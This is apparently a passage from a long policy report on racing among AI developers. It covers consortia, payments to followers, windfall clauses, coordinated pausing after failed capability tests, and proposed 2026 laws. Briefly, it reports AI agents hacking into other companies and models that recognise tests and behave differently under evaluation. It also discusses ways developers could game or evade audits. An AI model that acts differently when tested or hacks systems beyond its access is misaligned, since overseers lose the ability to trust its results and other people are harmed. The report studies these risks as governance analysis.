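So far no follower has stood down for a leader, and no group of developers has agreed on a joint pause, so it is unknown whether developers would keep such a pledge once it took effect. However, developers can remove a written promise before it becomes difficult to keep, and they have found it much easier to endorse a slowdown than to say when it should begin.

Suppose we start by assuming that the chance of a developer keeping a pledge that requires sacrifice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If Anthropic's decision in February counts as one failure, the best estimate falls from 50 percent to 33 percent, but the 95 percent range still runs from about 1 to 84 percent. If it doesn't count, because no pause was due, the estimate stays at 50 percent. OpenAI's pauses don't resolve this uncertainty either, since it stopped because of its own systems and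 had not promised a rival anything.

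## Would a consortium work better than one developer assisting another?

OpenAI promised to assist a careful rival but never specified what help it would give. Some kinds of help would give the leader more time for safety work, while others would only bring AGI sooner. Near-equal followers also have little reason to help a leader if they get nothing in return. In a consortium, several developers or governments share one project and its rewards, so they can agree on each member's share before anyone knows who would have won the race.

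### What one developer could give another

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways for laboratories to work together. They could test each other's models, exchange accident reports and safety methods, share computing power for safety work, or jointly build models for safety tests. A follower that stood down could go further and hand over staff, model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) or its whole business.

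Suppose A could build AGI in 12 months and C in 13, and making A's system safe would take another six months. B has stood down and wants to help A. If A won't let C overtake it, it can spend only as long on safety as its lead over C, which is one month.

| B's help | A could build AGI in | A's lead over C | Safety work needed | Share A can finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 month | 6 months | 17% |
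| Computing power that makes A 25 percent faster | 9.6 months | 3.4 months | 6 months | 57% |
| Staff who shorten the safety work by a third | 12 months | 1 month | 4 months | 25% |
| Both | 9.6 months | 3.4 months | 4 months | 85% |

Giving A computing power is more valuable here than giving it safety staff, but only if A uses the extra time for safety. If A deploys its system as soon as it works, AGI arrives 2.4 months earlier and is no safer. Safety staff help less when the lead is short, but they are unlikely to speed up AGI's arrival unless A moves them to other work.

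In Felstead's version, shared computing power is for safety work only, but this restriction is easy to get around. If A already uses 10 units for safety work and B gives it 10 more for that work, A can move its own 10 to capability research. To prevent this, B would need a promise about A's total, such as that A will use at least 20 units for safety work.

Safety research is different because B can give it to everyone. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, halving the delay that full precautions cause doubles the leader's safety level at any given lead, up to total safety. B doesn't have to know who the leader is or stop competing. But some safety research also makes models more capable. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of a method that lets a smaller, less opaque model match a larger one. Anyone who learned the method could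 use it to make the largest models much more powerful.

B's weights would probably add little to A's capability if the two developers are nearly equal. A could use B's model to check its own, but each extra copy of the weights is another that someone could steal. If A becomes careless, B can stop lending computing power at the end of any month, but it can't take back weights or research secrets. In a full merger, B hands over everything at once, so it gives up its place in the race and its means of putting pressure on A.

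### Why a merger of two can help the third

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) showed in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* that when some firms in a market merge and others stay out, the joint profit of the merging firms can fall. A market with three firms is enough to show why, and Dunaway (2017) sets one up for students in *Horizontal Merger Paradox*.

In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price falls by 1 for each extra unit, and the demand margin (the highest price any customer would pay minus the cost of making a unit) is also 1. Then each of *n* identical firms produces 1/(*n* + 1) and earns a profit of 1/(*n* + 1)².

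| | Pair's output | Outsider's output | Pair's joint profit | Outsider's profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Two merge | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.222 |

The merged firm produces less than the two did separately, to raise the price. If the outsider kept its output at 0.25, the merged firm would produce 0.375 and earn 0.141, so the merger would be profitable. But the outsider responds to the higher price by producing more, which turns the pair's gain into a loss. A merger of all three leaves no outsider to do this, and total profit rises to 0.25. In a market of four firms, even a merger of three loses money, and in a market of five, a merger of four only breaks even.

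A partial stand-down has a similar effect. When B withdraws in A's favour, A and B show restraint, but C gets much of the benefit. C may also speed up, as rivals sometimes do in Gan's model. All three developers might gain from a joint project, yet each would rather stay outside while the other two combine.

The comparison fails in one respect. The merged firm in the Cournot example is no stronger than the outsider, but AI developers that merge can pool their capabilities, including both sets of chips. In the earlier race game, the first developer to reach AGI gets 10 and any other gets 2. Leaving disasters aside, A and B can expect 9.33 between them from an equal three-way race. If they merge and still collect both their payoffs, they get 12 if their project wins and 4 if it loses. With an even chance against C, they would expect only 8. If the probability of winning were proportional to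 computing power, they would have a two-thirds chance and expect 9.33, the same as without merging.

A merger can also save money. In the Cournot example, the pair profits from merging if doing so lowers their cost per unit by slightly more than 3 percent of the demand margin. Two laboratories that no longer need separate training runs might save a much larger share. The outsider still benefits as long as the saving is below 25 percent of that margin.

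Customers in an ordinary market also don't face a disaster if firms produce too much. Suppose a three-way race has a 50 percent chance of ending in a disaster that wipes out all profits. With the Cournot profits, A and B would gain by merging if that raised the chance of avoiding disaster to more than 56 percent. If C responded by racing harder, the merger might lower that chance instead.

When firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, merging firms usually gain, but a firm that stays out gains more. The temptation to stay out is therefore a more reliable lesson for AI developers than the loss to firms that merge.

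### Paying followers to stop

In the race game, three equal developers expect 3.67 each from racing, after subtracting 1 for the risk of disaster. A follower that stands down gets 2, so the leader would have to pay each follower at least 1.67, or about 17 percent of the leader's prize. Paying both followers that minimum would leave the leader with 6.67.

Shares in the leader would be a sensible form of payment because, unlike a fixed sum, they gain value as the prize grows. The followers would still need protection against a leader that diluted their shares by issuing new ones, or ignored its shareholders once it had AGI. A profit-sharing contract would not affect control of the company, but the payments would depend on accounts the leader prepared.

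Shared ownership can make the race safer even if nobody stands down. Suppose the losers of a three-way race would otherwise get nothing, so enmity is 1. If each developer owns a quarter of each of the others, the winner keeps half of the prize and each loser gets a quarter. A rival's victory is now worth half as much to a developer as its own, which lowers enmity to 0.5. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this doubles the leader's safety level whenever its lead is small.

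Developers could also promise part of the prize to the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donating a share of any extremely large profits. The suggested rates work like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of it, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent of it, and 50 percent on profits above that. A company that made $5 trillion in profit in a year when gross world product was $268 trillion would owe $488 billion, just under 10 percent of its profits.

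O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that it could also reduce the danger of a race. They added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model by having the winner donate a share τ of its prize. The variable *d* measures how much the developers dislike the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*), because a larger donation leaves a smaller prize to compete for, and the winner and loser benefit equally from the causes that receive the donation.

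The table applies their formulas to the example from the start of this report, in which the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5. It assumes that *d* is 0.4.

| Arrangement | Leader's safety level | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with no clause | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Winner donates half | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Winner donates 71 percent | 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Follower stands down unpaid | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

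A follower does better under the 71 percent clause than by standing down, and the leader still chooses total safety. No developer has to leave the race or judge whether a rival deserves help.

Near-equal developers would have to promise a far larger share of the prize. If the lead is only 0.02, the leader will choose total safety only if the winner has to donate at least 98 percent of its prize. Donating half raises the safety level only from 0.04 to 0.064. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a top rate of 50 percent, so their version would make a close race only slightly safer.

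Developers might still accept a severe clause because a close race is so bad for them. Suppose they sign before learning their positions, with the range of capabilities and enmity both at 0.5. Two developers would rather promise the whole prize than race, unless they consider the donation at least 75 percent as bad as a disaster. The figure is 83 percent for three developers and 90 percent for five. Bova and colleagues conclude that the reasons to join grow stronger as the competition becomes more dangerous.

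The clause in their model takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so one outsider can block it. They also find that developers seldom want to leave the agreement after learning who is ahead, although the leader would like to weaken it. That result covers the period before anyone wins, but a winner with AGI could refuse to pay and might be powerful enough to disrupt a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that good drafting can't fully prevent a determined company from breaking its promise.

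They also argue that signing costs a company little because its chance of ever making such profits is small, 1 percent in their example. One of three near-equal developers close to AGI might put its chance at one in three, so the argument is much stronger for signing early.

### When no division of the gains is stable

A consortium of all three developers has more to share than any pair, but it can still break up if two members would do better by leaving together. In game theory, the core is the set of ways to divide the gains that give no group a reason to leave. Sometimes the core is empty, meaning no such division exists.

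Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* gives a test for three players. Suppose any pair can get *a* by itself and all three together can get *b*. Each pair's shares must add up to at least *a*, or the pair would do better alone. Adding up the shares of all three pairs counts every player twice, so 2*b* must be at least 3*a*, which means the three together must get at least one and a half times as much as a pair.

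In the race game, A, B and C have 14 to divide if they build AGI together. Suppose a pair that left and pooled its resources would beat the third developer 80 percent of the time. If we ignore disasters, the pair would expect 10.4. The consortium would need 15.6 to give every pair that much, so some pair would gain by leaving however the 14 is divided. With equal shares of 4.67, for example, A and B would leave to get 5.2 each. C would expect only 3.6 alone, so it could offer A 5.5 to change sides and keep 4.9 for itself. B would then expect 3.6 and could make C a better offer.

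Fear of disaster makes the consortium more stable. If each developer loses 1 whenever anyone races, a breakaway pair expects 8.4, and the consortium needs to be worth only 12.6 to hold together. If each loses more than 1.33, even a pair certain to win would rather stay. Developers that think the risk is small are therefore the most likely to break up a joint project, even if the others offer them a fair share.

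Whether members can pay each other also matters. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, Moldovanu (1992) studied games without such payments and found that only a coalition of two can form when the core is empty. With three AI developers, this would leave one near-equal competitor outside the consortium.

Ray warns that this kind of test can mislead when a group's payoff depends on what outsiders do, as in the Cournot market. If all three firms merge, each earns 0.083. No pair wants to leave, because its combined payoff would fall from 0.167 to at most 0.125. A single firm that left would earn 0.111 if the other two stayed merged, but only 0.0625 if they separated. The other two would rather separate, since their combined payoff is 0.125 apart and 0.111 together. The single firm can foresee this, so it stays.

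Two firms lose profit by merging alone, which therefore helps hold a merger of three together. Cost savings can remove this protection. If merging lowers the members' costs by between about 3 and 7 percent of the demand margin, two firms would stay merged after the third left, and the third would earn more outside. Above about 7 percent, the pair would be so efficient that the third firm would earn more by staying.

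An AI consortium could adopt a rule that it will dissolve if any leading developer leaves. This rule works like a minimum-participation clause and is just as hard to believe if the remaining members would gain by continuing.

### Three designs

Most detailed proposals for a joint AGI project put governments in charge instead of companies. The table compares three of them.

| | CERN-like laboratory | Intelsat-like venture | Exclusive multinational project (MAGIC) |
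|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States | The US and eight other founders; other countries and companies can invest | Any state that signs the treaty |
| Control | One vote per state | Votes by shareholding, with 52 percent for the US | Member states, under a treaty |
| Benefits | Published research | Returns on investment, with some shares reserved for cooperative countries | Shared equitably among signatories |
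| Outsiders | Can continue their own work | Access and shares if they stop frontier training; otherwise no AI-related trade | May not develop advanced AI |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a 2024 news report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had backed a €100 billion "CERN for AI", modeled on the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN has no commercial rivals trying to build a better collider, but an AI laboratory on the same model would add another developer to the race unless OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined it or stopped.

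Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites, is a closer match because it built something with both commercial and strategic value. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Members invested money, earned a return and had free access to the technology. The US began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans.

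The telephone company AT&T had planned its own satellite network and led in important parts of the technology. The US government instead created a new company, COMSAT, to manage the international system, and reserved half of its shares for telephone and telegraph carriers such as AT&T. A leading AI developer might likewise accept a joint project more readily if it received a stake in it.

Intelsat's first agreement barred members from supporting rival regional systems. Nine years later, a new agreement capped the US vote at 40 percent and let members set up separate systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. An AGI project might need its monopoly for only a few critical years.

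Near-equality weakens the comparison with Intelsat. European governments considered threatening to build their own satellite system, but they lacked the technology and, realising this, took the best terms they could get. Three near-equal AI developers could each carry on alone. Forethought also expects that more equal bargaining power would slow negotiations, and Intelsat's founders, whose power was less equal, still took two years to get from the American law to the first agreement. OpenAI's typical trigger for standing down comes about two years before AGI, so developers that waited for it before starting talks could finish too late.

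Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on this history. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would own 52 percent of the project, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Countries that kept to the rules would share 10 percent, and new investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI. If it hired all three, it wouldn't have to identify which company was ahead. A company that didn't get a contract could still buy shares.

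Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition may matter more. Companies could own shares but not vote, so if they bought all of the 23 percent and their shares dropped out of the count, the US would hold 68 percent of the votes. That would be enough to meet the first condition alone, but the US would still need five other founders to agree.

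The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approves them. This limit may be too high to stop outsiders, since an Anthropic co-founder has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that computing power. The project could change the limit as training becomes more efficient. Forethought presents such details as first guesses.

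Hausenloy and colleagues would go further and make their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would require cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ operations, and would restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join. This would address the problem of an outsider gaining from everyone else's restraint, but it requires nearly every country with advanced chips to take part. Hausenloy and colleagues do not assess whether such a ban is politically feasible.

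The proposals also differ in how they would use a lead. MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and stop if it couldn't show they were safe. Forethought's project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in return for a project that can stop and start when it needs to. As with computing power that B gives to A, the benefit depends on whether the project slows down once it is ahead.

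### Would a consortium have too much power?

A consortium that controlled the only AGI would have no competitor to limit what it did. Its members might use the system against other countries, or a small group within the consortium might take control. Forethought's main reservations about an international project include concentration of power, bureaucracy and poor decisions.

It proposes several physical safeguards against a takeover by the US. Only half of the data centres would be in the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use a complete copy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds internal auditors, a team that measures risks independently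 of the people managing them, and a plan for responding if insiders try to seize power.

These measures protect members from one another better than they protect outsiders from the members. Countries outside Forethought's project would receive some shares and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If the founders agreed to break that promise, outsiders could do little to stop them.

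The objection that a consortium concentrates power is more serious when compared with some alternatives than with others. A stop-and-assist clause also ends with a single project, but one company controls it, probably with fewer checks than a consortium would have, so the objection probably applies even more strongly to the clause. Continued competition among three near-equal developers spreads power more widely, at least while it lasts. But if the first to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, competition will only delay the concentration of power, and nobody will have agreed on limits for the winner.

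Competition can also produce better research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one central institution. Suppose three groups each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding a safety method that AGI needs. The chance that at least one finds it is 66 percent. But if they race and keep their discoveries secret, the chance that the winner has the method is only 30 percent, assuming that finding it doesn't affect who wins. A consortium could keep the 66 percent chance by letting the groups pursue separate ideas and share results, but could lose it by choosing a single approach too early. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though more sites would make the work harder to secure and control.

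## What could a shared evaluation body settle?

Competing developers that won't merge their projects could still share a testing body. The body would test all their frontier models against the same threshold, and every developer would follow the same rule once a model crossed it, so nobody would need to know who was ahead.

Testing errors would also do less damage. An error of about six weeks of progress, which is typical of Epoch AI's index, can make the wrong developer look like the leader. If a threshold test were equally imprecise, the body might stop everyone six weeks too early or too late, but it wouldn't make the wrong developer the winner. The body could also allow for error by setting the threshold about ten weeks of progress below the dangerous level, which would give it a 95 percent chance of catching a model that had just reached that level.

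### From a failed test to a joint pause

In 2023 OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a procedure the same year:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. The developer also holds back related research and restricts access to similar models it has already released.
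3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers.
4. The other developers stop the same kinds of work on similar models.
5. The developer isolates the failed model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
6. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Developers would pause only after a model fails a test, so the scheme isn't a general moratorium. It also goes further than Anthropic's original promise to pause, because when one developer's model fails, the others would pause too. Nobody can restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, so Alaga and Schuett would ask members to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

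*Coordinated Pausing* doesn't define how dangerous a model must be to fail, or how alike two models must be to count as "similar". In a survey it cites, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but it is much harder to agree on what "sufficiently" means.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to make it work.

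| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers stop | Who notifies the others | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Whistleblowers and the public | The developer, by publishing its results | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with penalties in a contract | The developer whose model failed | The developers together |
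| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They consider voluntary pausing the easiest version to start and the least reliable. Under a pausing agreement, a developer could still carry on and pay the penalty. They find a shared auditor the most promising version for the near term, because every developer would face the same tests and the auditor could see inside each company. They eventually want a legal requirement, though they warn that laws take time, companies may lobby for weak ones, and regulators may not enforce them.

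### Three developers, weeks apart

Suppose A's model fails a test today. B would reach the same threshold in four weeks and C in eight. A needs 12 weeks to find out what went wrong and add safeguards, and all three progress at the same speed when they are working. The table shows where each would be after those 12 weeks. A negative number means the developer is still below the threshold.

| What happens | Weeks stopped (A, B, C) | Weeks of progress past the threshold (A, B, C) |
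|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing, and only A pauses | 12, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 4 |
| Pausing agreement, but B works in secret for the first six weeks | 12, 6, 12 | 0, 2, −8 |
| Shared auditor or legal requirement, and everyone stops with A | 12, 12, 12 | 0, −4, −8 |
| Each stops only at the threshold, and A shares its safeguards | 12, 8, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

If pausing is voluntary, A alone loses ground. It goes from four weeks ahead of B to eight weeks behind, while B and C both develop models more capable than the one that failed. If A can foresee this, it has a strong reason to make sure its model passes, and it may be running the tests itself.

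Under the pausing agreement, B works secretly for six weeks and turns a four-week deficit into a two-week lead. The penalty would have to be larger than that lead is worth. C keeps its promise and falls from four weeks behind B to ten. Letting the developers decide together when to resume is also a problem because B and C are still below the threshold and would like to restart before A is ready. If a majority were enough, they could outvote A in the first week.

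A shared auditor or a regulator that could enforce the pause would keep the gaps between developers as they were. All three would lose 12 weeks, although B and C would lose some of them on models that are not yet dangerous. The main difference is that only the regulator could stop a developer that never signed, and only in the regulator's own country.

The rule in the last row burdens followers least, since no developer stops before its own model reaches the threshold. It also gives developers less reason to race to the threshold, because the first to arrive loses its lead while it waits. But it sets A back more than its rivals, and leaves all three exactly level with models at the threshold. A could protect its lead by keeping its safeguards to itself. B would then need its own 12 weeks and resume in week 16, and C would resume in week 20. The rule would therefore have to require A to share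 its safeguards.

A joint stop preserves A's lead, so A has less reason to cheat on the test than if it had to stop alone. A could even have a reason to fail on purpose. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leader might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors, and that a lagging developer might trigger one to catch up. In this example, C would gain eight weeks on A if the pause covered A's model but C's didn't count as similar. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection as defences.

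### What the body would have to decide

Anthropic's June pledge included no trigger for a pause, no condition for lifting one, and no adjudicator. A shared body could supply all three, but its decisions would be difficult even if everyone trusted it.

A trigger that stops everyone magnifies the effect of a false alarm. Suppose three developers each test four models a year, and each test has a 5 percent chance of failing a safe model. A developer on its own would have a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If any failure stops all three, the chance of an unnecessary joint pause is 46 percent.

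A joint trigger also catches more real dangers. If a test detects a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and all three developers have one, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one model will fail, as long as the test's errors are independent. The errors may not be independent if every model takes the same test and that test has a blind spot. Alaga and Schuett note that varied tests can reveal problems that a single standard would miss, but make it harder to agree on what counts as a failure.

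The body could reduce false alarms by requiring a developer to stop at once if its model failed a test, and requiring its rivals to stop only if a second, independent test confirmed the result. This would cut the chance of an unnecessary joint pause from 46 percent to 3 percent a year. If three models were dangerous, the body would still have a 95 percent chance of confirming the danger in at least one of them.

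Deciding when to lift a pause takes more judgment. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the model should pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed, but they expect that whoever decides will need some discretion. Developers that kept finding better training methods during the pause could also make a sudden leap when it ended. Banning all research would prevent this, but it would also stop the safety work that the pause is for. Some safety methods also make models more capable. Alaga and Schuett would limit the data and computing power that developers could use for safety work during the pause.

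The body also has to decide which developers to cover. According to BestHub, the law Anthropic proposed in June would require testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but they could miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

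Detecting secret work is probably the hardest of these tasks. In the example, B gained a week for every week its work went unnoticed. An auditor can check whether a developer has released the same model it submitted for testing by comparing the two models' answers to secret questions or their hashes (short codes computed from the weights, which change if the weights do). Neither check would reveal a model that the developer never submitted. To find one, the auditor would need help from employees or cloud-computing companies, or evaluators who could move freely inside the laboratory. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

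### What exists already

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. The exercise showed that rivals could test each other, but it didn't cover the unreleased models that matter most in a close race, and neither company had promised to stop if a model did badly. Such testing had been one of the least popular ideas in the expert survey, with an average rating of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. People who worked at AGI laboratories rated it somewhat higher, at 1.2, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

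Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. Alaga and Schuett proposed that the Forum require members to report failed tests and to pause whenever any member's model failed. In March 2025, its members agreed to tell each other about certain risks and security problems. This agreement could help with notification, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pause.

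Government institutes in the US and the UK also test frontier models, mostly by agreement with developers. In June 2026 a frontier developer proposed strengthening the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the government's main evaluator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Under the proposal, the center would also measure how far AI was improving itself.

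A possible shared auditor has begun work at one of the three leading developers. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals could do the job. ARC Evals later became METR, and in October 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If OpenAI and Google made similar agreements, METR would be close to a shared auditor. But it would also need permission to tell each company when another's model failed, and all three would have to promise to stop.

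Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how developers would respond together if prevention failed. This is because a company that pays to prepare a joint response bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations commit to procedures in advance and have a permanent place to coordinate.

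### Four proposals from 2026

Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. All three proposed outside testing of models before release and a body that could restrict access to dangerous ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added to his plan in November, and OpenAI made another proposal the same day.

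| Proposal | What it resembles | What the body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund to regulate their own industry | Review models voluntarily at first, and perhaps later decide which could enter the market |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage |
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration | Block releases, with evaluators inside laboratories and a required wait before a new model helps build the next |
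| OpenAI, November | No existing body | Not specified, but developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each capability threshold |

The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful" and Musk called it "a good starting point". The plan is also the easiest to accept because it begins with voluntary reviews.

The summer plans mostly concern model releases. Such plans would protect the public from a dangerous product, but they might do little to slow a race among near-equal developers, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research. Coordinated pausing also covers training, and the November proposals come closer to that approach.

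OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that careful companies aren't left behind, as A is under voluntary pausing. Its proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI can get would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing, with perplexity as a possible measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. In its policy plans, OpenAI has also promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards, "with or without government support".

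Amodei was more specific, recommending a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait would start the day a developer's own model finished training, so nobody would have to compare models across companies. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and may lengthen it.

A developer could still use its previous model while it waited, so the wait would delay research by less than its full length. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait loses about two days of progress, and a wait of 60 to 90 days loses 10 to 15. If the new model doubles the speed, the same waits lose 7 days and 30 to 45 days. The rule therefore has more effect as AI becomes better at improving itself, which is the danger Amodei wants the rule to address. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with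 AI's help, but that help comes from several generations of models, so a 14-day wait probably loses less than a week now.

Anthropic gave up more time when it postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If A delayed by six weeks in the earlier example, its four-week lead over B would become a two-week deficit.

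### The bills before Congress

Only governments can impose these rules on a developer that refuses to join. On July 23, two days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked into other companies, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

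Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Amodei opposes such a trade and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

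By early December there were three main proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. One is a revised FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) also called for a law putting independent monitors inside every AI company.

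The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating a race. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. A power to block one dangerous model is narrower than a coordinated pause, because blocking A's model does not automatically stop B and C from building similar ones.

### Gamed tests and rules that favour incumbents

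Developers may train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. To make this harder, Alaga and Schuett would use private questions, keep some of the methods secret and involve people at several stages. But these measures make it harder for outsiders to check that the tests are fair. Some recent models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Embedded evaluators would help here too, because an auditor inside the laboratory can compare test results with how a model behaves in ordinary use.

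Critics also fear that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. A complicated certification process would favour OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have the lawyers and security staff to handle it, over start-ups and open-source developers. The risk is especially high for a body funded by the companies it regulates. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, each developer would hire at least one independent evaluator to review its tests and risk reports. This would cost less than building a new agency, but a developer could look for a lenient evaluator. A single auditor for all developers would prevent this but would give one organisation the power to stop the whole industry.

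### Followers and outsiders

Stopping a developer whose own model is harmless can seem unfair, so the body could exempt any developer too far behind to reach the threshold during the pause. In a 12-week pause, a developer 40 weeks away would still be 28 weeks short at the end, so stopping it would achieve little. C is only eight weeks away and would reach the threshold before the pause ended. Even if the body let C work for four weeks and then stopped it, C would draw level with B, which had been idle throughout. Among near-equal developers, any exemption for a less dangerous follower would make another developer lose its place.

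Developers abroad are a harder problem. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought that critics exaggerated the risk of China catching up during a pause. They expected pauses to be short, export controls to limit China's chip supply, and fear of their government's reaction to make Chinese companies less interested in frontier models. The last expectation has not held up well, since Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models. Their success also weakens Altman's plan to use access to American models as leverage.

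Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls, and he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could carry news of a failed test, but China would still have to decide whether to stop its own developers.

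How much a pause helps an outsider depends on how often pauses happen. A developer 26 weeks behind A would be 14 weeks behind after one 12-week pause and two weeks behind after a second. Alaga and Schuett want developers to pause every time a model fails, so a couple of false alarms could use up most of the members' lead.

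## Is it lawful for competitors to agree to stand down?

Developers that agree to pause may be breaking the law, even if the pause makes the race much safer. Competition (antitrust) law forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a mutual stand-down pledge is such an agreement.

### Why a pause resembles a cartel

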